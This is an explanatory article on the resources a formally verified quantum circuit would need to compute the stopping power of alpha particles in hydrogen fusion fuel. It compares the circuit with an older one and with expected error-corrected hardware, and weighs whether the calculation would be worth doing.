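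Zhang and colleagues also measured how much code people still have to read. Their proof of the attack on RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, draws on about 193,000 lines of Lean. A reader who already trusts the framework needs to read roughly 830 of those lines (0.43%), but this rises to about 4,400 for a reader who doesn't, because the meaning of the theorem depends on the framework's definitions. Shirobokov and colleagues give no such figure for the fusion circuit, but they have published the library, the specification and the verified solution, so outside researchers can check the definitions.

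## What a full calculation would still require

A full calculation takes 500 runs, because each run ends with a single, very noisy measurement of the alpha particle's energy.

| | Older circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 |
| T gates, average run | 9.59 × 10^11 | 1.06 × 10^11 |
| T gates, 500 runs | 4.80 × 10^14 | 5.29 × 10^13 |
| Spacetime cost, 500 runs | 2.71 × 10^18 | 2.29 × 10^17 |

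More runs do not require more qubits, because one machine can do the runs one after another and reset its qubits each time. The runs are independent, so ten machines could share them and finish in a tenth of the time. This would take ten times as many qubits, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time would stay the same.

Shirobokov and colleagues prove how much computation all 500 runs require, but mostly quote the average for one. They consider the average more informative because a machine only has to preserve its superposition during one run at a time. An uncorrected error spoils only the run in which it occurs.

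### What 500 runs would yield

A full calculation gives one number, the electronic stopping power of hydrogen at one density and temperature for an alpha particle at one velocity. Rubin and colleagues expect the 50 measurements at each evolution time to average over both the electrons' thermal motion and the spread of the wave packet, but they left a full test to later work.

Even that one number would be rough, because the measured energies vary widely from run to run. With 50 measurements at each of the ten times, the standard error of the stopping power is about 4.8 electronvolts per angstrom (an angstrom is a tenth of a nanometer). Bethe's formula for fast particles in a gas of free electrons gives a stopping power of roughly 50 electronvolts per angstrom at this velocity and density, so the error would be about 10%.

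Rubin and colleagues aim for an error of 0.1 to 0.5 electronvolts per angstrom. By the same arithmetic, an error of 0.5 would take about 46,000 runs and an error of 0.1 more than a million, far more than their numerical tests suggested.

Each additional velocity needs another full calculation. Ten velocities at one density and temperature would take 5,000 runs with a total spacetime cost of 2.29 × 10^18, almost as much as the older circuit would need for a single velocity. Implosion codes also need stopping powers for many densities and temperatures.

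The correctness theorem already covers every arrangement of the protons and every allowed velocity up to about 4 atomic units, so changing either requires no new proof and does not raise the proved limit on the resources the circuit needs. A different temperature changes only the orbitals in which the electrons start. A different density would need a new specification and a new proof, because the current specification fixes both the number of protons and the volume of the cube. Velocities above about 4 atomic units would also need a new specification and proof. An alpha particle moves faster than that on the first part of its path, because fusion produces it at about 6 atomic units.

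The longest run the theorem covers may also be too short for slow alpha particles. At a velocity of 1 atomic unit, an alpha particle travels only 10 bohr in that run, less than the width of the cube. The classical calculation for a proton in dense carbon discarded the first 0.4 nanometers of the path, or about 7.6 bohr. If hydrogen behaves similarly, very little of the path would remain for fitting a line. Longer runs would solve this, but they need more gates and an extension of the proof.

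Other materials can take far more computation. Rubin and colleagues also studied a proton moving through carbon and through deuterium, both at ten grams per cubic centimeter. The carbon system needs 8,841 logical qubits, and the deuterium system, which has 1,729 electrons, needs 33,038. By the formula used for the hydrogen baseline, a full calculation for carbon takes about 7 times as many T gates as the older circuit needs for hydrogen, and one for deuterium takes about 290 times as many. The agents did not work on either system, so it is unclear how much of the 11.8-fold saving would carry over.

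### The size of machine one run needs

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with published estimates of the largest circuits that two classes of future error-corrected machine could run. For application-scale machines, the estimates center on 10^4 logical qubits and 10^11 T gates.

| | Logical qubits | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for medium-term machines | 500 to 2,000 | 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 |
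| Limit for application-scale machines | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3 × 10^10 to 3 × 10^11 |
| Older fusion circuit, average run | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10^11 |
| New fusion circuit, average run | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10^11 |

The older circuit's average run has about three times as many T gates as the highest estimate of what an application-scale machine could run. Only its shortest runs, with about 1.7 × 10^11 T gates, would fit. The new circuit's average run is near the middle of the range of estimates, and its longest run, with 1.9 × 10^11 T gates, is still within it. But the estimates span a factor of ten, and if real machines turn out to be at the low end, only the new circuit's shortest runs will fit.

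Neither fusion fuel circuit comes close to fitting on a medium-term machine. The new one needs more than twice as many qubits and 35 times as many T gates as the highest estimates for that class. The agents' circuit for cytochrome P450 does fit, since it uses 333 logical qubits, according to 凤凰网, and its spacetime volume implies about 1.3 × 10^9 T gates.

The first useful error-corrected machines will probably be smaller still. In *Beyond NISQ*, a published version of a December 2024 talk, Preskill (2025) describes "megaquop" machines that can perform about a million quantum operations. Such a machine might, for example, run 10,000 layers of gates on 100 logical qubits. Preskill roughly guesses that it would need tens of thousands of good physical qubits. He says application-scale machines are "still a rather distant goal".

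A megaquop machine can perform a million operations, and an average run of the new fusion circuit has about 100,000 times as many T gates. The real gap is larger, because the million is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of layers. The closest equivalent for the fusion circuit is its spacetime cost of 4.59 × 10^14, about 460 million times the megaquop machine's million operations.

The spacetime cost also gives a rough idea of how reliable the machine must be. A run with 4,338 qubits and 1.06 × 10^11 steps has about 4.59 × 10^14 opportunities for an uncorrected error. For a run to average fewer than one such error, the chance of an error at each opportunity must be below about 2 × 10^-15. The corresponding error probability for a megaquop machine is about 10^-6.

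### An illustration of the running time

Suppose a machine performs a million T gates per second, one after another. This rate is an assumption made for illustration, and the running times would be:

| | Older circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One average run | 11 days | 29 hours |
| 500 runs | 15 years | 1.7 years |

A million T gates per second is optimistic for a machine that performs them one at a time. Preskill reports that one round of error checks takes about a microsecond on Willow, a superconducting chip from Google Quantum AI. An ordinary computer then has to work out from the checks which errors occurred, which took about 63 microseconds on average in Google's experiment, plus about 10 to send the data. A machine often needs this result before it can go on, because the correction that follows a T gate depends on a measurement. If it waited that long after every T gate, the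 times in the table would be more than 70 times longer.

Faster decoding would shorten the wait. The companies Riverlane and Rigetti have reduced it in small experiments with specialized chips. Performing T gates in parallel would also help. But gates on some hardware, including machines that use atoms as qubits, can be orders of magnitude slower than superconducting gates.

Rare faults are also more likely during long runs. Superconducting chips have occasional error bursts, in which too many qubits fail at once for the error-correcting code to repair. Google's engineers reduced these bursts from one every ten seconds on earlier hardware to about one an hour on Willow. At the time of the talk, nobody clearly understood what caused the remaining bursts. At one burst an hour, a 29-hour run would have about 29, and an 11-day run more than 260. The new circuit lowers the number, but a machine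 running it would still have to prevent the bursts or survive them.

### What experiments had shown by the end of 2024

Several groups had already computed with logical qubits when Preskill gave the talk. A team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra ran circuits on 48 logical qubits, using a device with 280 physical qubits. Atom Computing and Microsoft ran an algorithm on 28 logical qubits, and Quantinuum and Microsoft entangled 12.

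These experiments mostly detected errors without correcting them, and the researchers discarded any run in which they detected one. That works only for short circuits. If one gate in a thousand causes an error, about 37% of runs with 1,000 gates finish without an error, but only about one in 22,000 runs with 10,000 gates does. A circuit with 10^11 T gates needs a machine that corrects errors during the run, and these devices could do only a few rounds of error checks.

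Willow could do millions of rounds of error correction, but in that experiment Google's team was preserving stored information. Logical gates between error-corrected qubits were still a goal for later hardware. The most important result was that errors became rarer as the code grew. A code's size is usually given as its distance, d, and in the type Google used, a logical qubit takes roughly 2d² physical qubits. The logical error rate halved when the distance rose from 3 to 5, and halved again from 5 to 7.

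Two years later, in November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues still expected early error-corrected processors to manage roughly a million operations. They said that running simulations like the fusion one on early hardware would take further improvements of several orders of magnitude.

The early news coverage includes little independent assessment. 凤凰网, for example, largely restates Google's figures and repeats the company's caution that the result only lowers the resources the algorithms need.

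### What the resource count leaves out

Shirobokov and colleagues' largest omission is the total number of physical qubits the fusion circuit would need. That number would depend heavily on the quality of the hardware.

Better physical qubits could make the machine much smaller without any change to the circuit. The fusion circuit needs an error rate of 2 × 10^-15, about 500 million times lower than the roughly 10^-6 of a megaquop machine. If each increase of 2 in the code distance halves the error rate, roughly as on Willow, the distance has to grow by 58, and each logical qubit would need more than 6,000 physical qubits. On better hardware, where each increase of 2 cuts the error rate tenfold, the distance would have to grow by only about 18. These figures are rough extrapolations.

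The count of 4,338 logical qubits also excludes the space between them. On a flat chip, two distant logical qubits can interact only through a free path, which requires additional physical qubits. So does the equipment that prepares magic states for the T gates. Engineers have to decide where to put all of this and how to schedule it, and a poor layout could make the machine wait for a free path or the next magic state. Shirobokov and colleagues want to extend their specifications to error-correcting codes, routing and layout, so that agents can optimize these together with the circuit.

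The count also excludes preparing the starting state and reading out the result, but this omission seems harmless. Rubin and colleagues describe a way to prepare the electrons using a number of gates that grows roughly with the number of electrons times the number of possible momenta for each one. For the benchmark, that is 218 × 250,047, or about 55 million. An average run of the new circuit has nearly 2,000 times as many T gates. The formula leaves out a constant factor and some slowly growing terms, but they would have to multiply the number by hundreds to matter much. Preparing the alpha particle takes far fewer gates, and readout only requires measuring the particle's 24 qubits.

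### When spacetime cost is misleading

Spacetime cost assumes that every logical qubit takes up the same space throughout the run and the machine uses up magic states at a fixed rate. In their appendix on hardware, Shirobokov and colleagues name two kinds of machine for which this is wrong.

On a machine that performs T gates in parallel, the running time depends on the longest chain of successive T gates, called the T depth, and the extra equipment for preparing magic states takes up space. On some other machines, a qubit that only holds data takes fewer resources than one taking part in a calculation, for example because the machine stores idle qubits in codes that pack many logical qubits together. This could matter a lot for the fusion circuit, because 91% of its qubits store the particles.

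Shirobokov and colleagues expect early machines to be limited more by qubits than by gates. If so, a circuit with fewer qubits would be worth having even if its spacetime cost were higher. The new fusion circuit's qubit count could not be reduced much, because so few of its qubits are ancillas. A machine with 3,000 logical qubits could not store the benchmark's particles in the form this circuit uses, however many gates it could perform.

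The new circuit has fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the older one, so it is better under any sensible weighting of the two, but the size of the improvement depends on the weighting. The improvement is a factor of 1.30 if only qubits matter and about 9 if only T gates do. If qubits are scarce enough to justify squaring their number (Q² × 𝒯), the factor is about 15.

The reply does not fully answer the point about parallel T gates, because the paper gives no T depth for the fusion circuit. The new circuit still probably has a lower T depth also, because walk steps must run one after another and it has 12.8 times fewer of them. Its total T depth would be greater only if each step were more than 12.8 times as deep as a step in the older circuit.

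### Whether the calculation would be worth doing

The quantum calculation would avoid TDDFT's uncontrolled approximation of the electrons' motion. But each stopping power would take hundreds of runs or more, so the calculation could not replace the fast models that implosion codes rely on. More realistically, researchers could use a few reliable quantum results to check TDDFT, and then use TDDFT to check the faster models.

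A smaller calculation might be enough for some of these checks. Rubin and colleagues describe a reduced version of the benchmark with 29 moving particles, which needs 1,749 logical qubits with the older method. Its cube is too small to give a realistic stopping power for the fuel, but TDDFT can simulate the same system, so comparing the two results would show how large TDDFT's error is there.

A check would be most useful near the Bragg peak, where the theoretical uncertainties are largest. The benchmark's velocity is well above the peak, and theory is most reliable for fast particles. *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak*, from 2017, notes that the few existing measurements of ion stopping in plasmas were mostly at high velocities, where they agreed with theory. The proved circuit can simulate the lower velocities near the peak, but the short path is a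 problem there, and Rubin and colleagues expect calculations at or below the peak to need higher precision.

The same experiment shows that progress is possible without waiting for a quantum computer. The team measured slower ions near the peak precisely enough to rule out several standard models, and the results supported theories that treat strong collisions between ions and electrons in detail. However, the target was a highly ionized plasma, which is easier to describe than warm dense matter, so the results do not show which model is right for fuel on its way to ignition.

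Classical methods could also improve enough to weaken the case for a quantum calculation before a suitable machine exists. This has partly happened to another of DeepMind's benchmarks, a simplified model of cytochrome P450. Shirobokov and colleagues, whose circuit targets this model, acknowledge that an advanced classical method running on graphics processors can now solve it. The model leaves out too much to answer the chemical question, and larger versions may still need a quantum computer.

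Stopping power is probably a safer choice. Rubin and colleagues note that the lowest-energy states of many molecules and materials have a simple pattern of entanglement, which classical programs can use. Electrons that a fast particle has just disturbed are far from their lowest-energy state, so the pattern helps classical programs less. Preskill also thinks the motion of quantum systems far from equilibrium is a promising subject for early quantum computers, but warns that classical simulations of it are "advancing impressively".

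Classical methods are more practical for now because they run on existing computers, and a better approximation or a new measurement could improve them within a few years. The value of the quantum calculation will depend on how uncertain TDDFT still is near the Bragg peak when a quantum computer can run 10^11 T gates.
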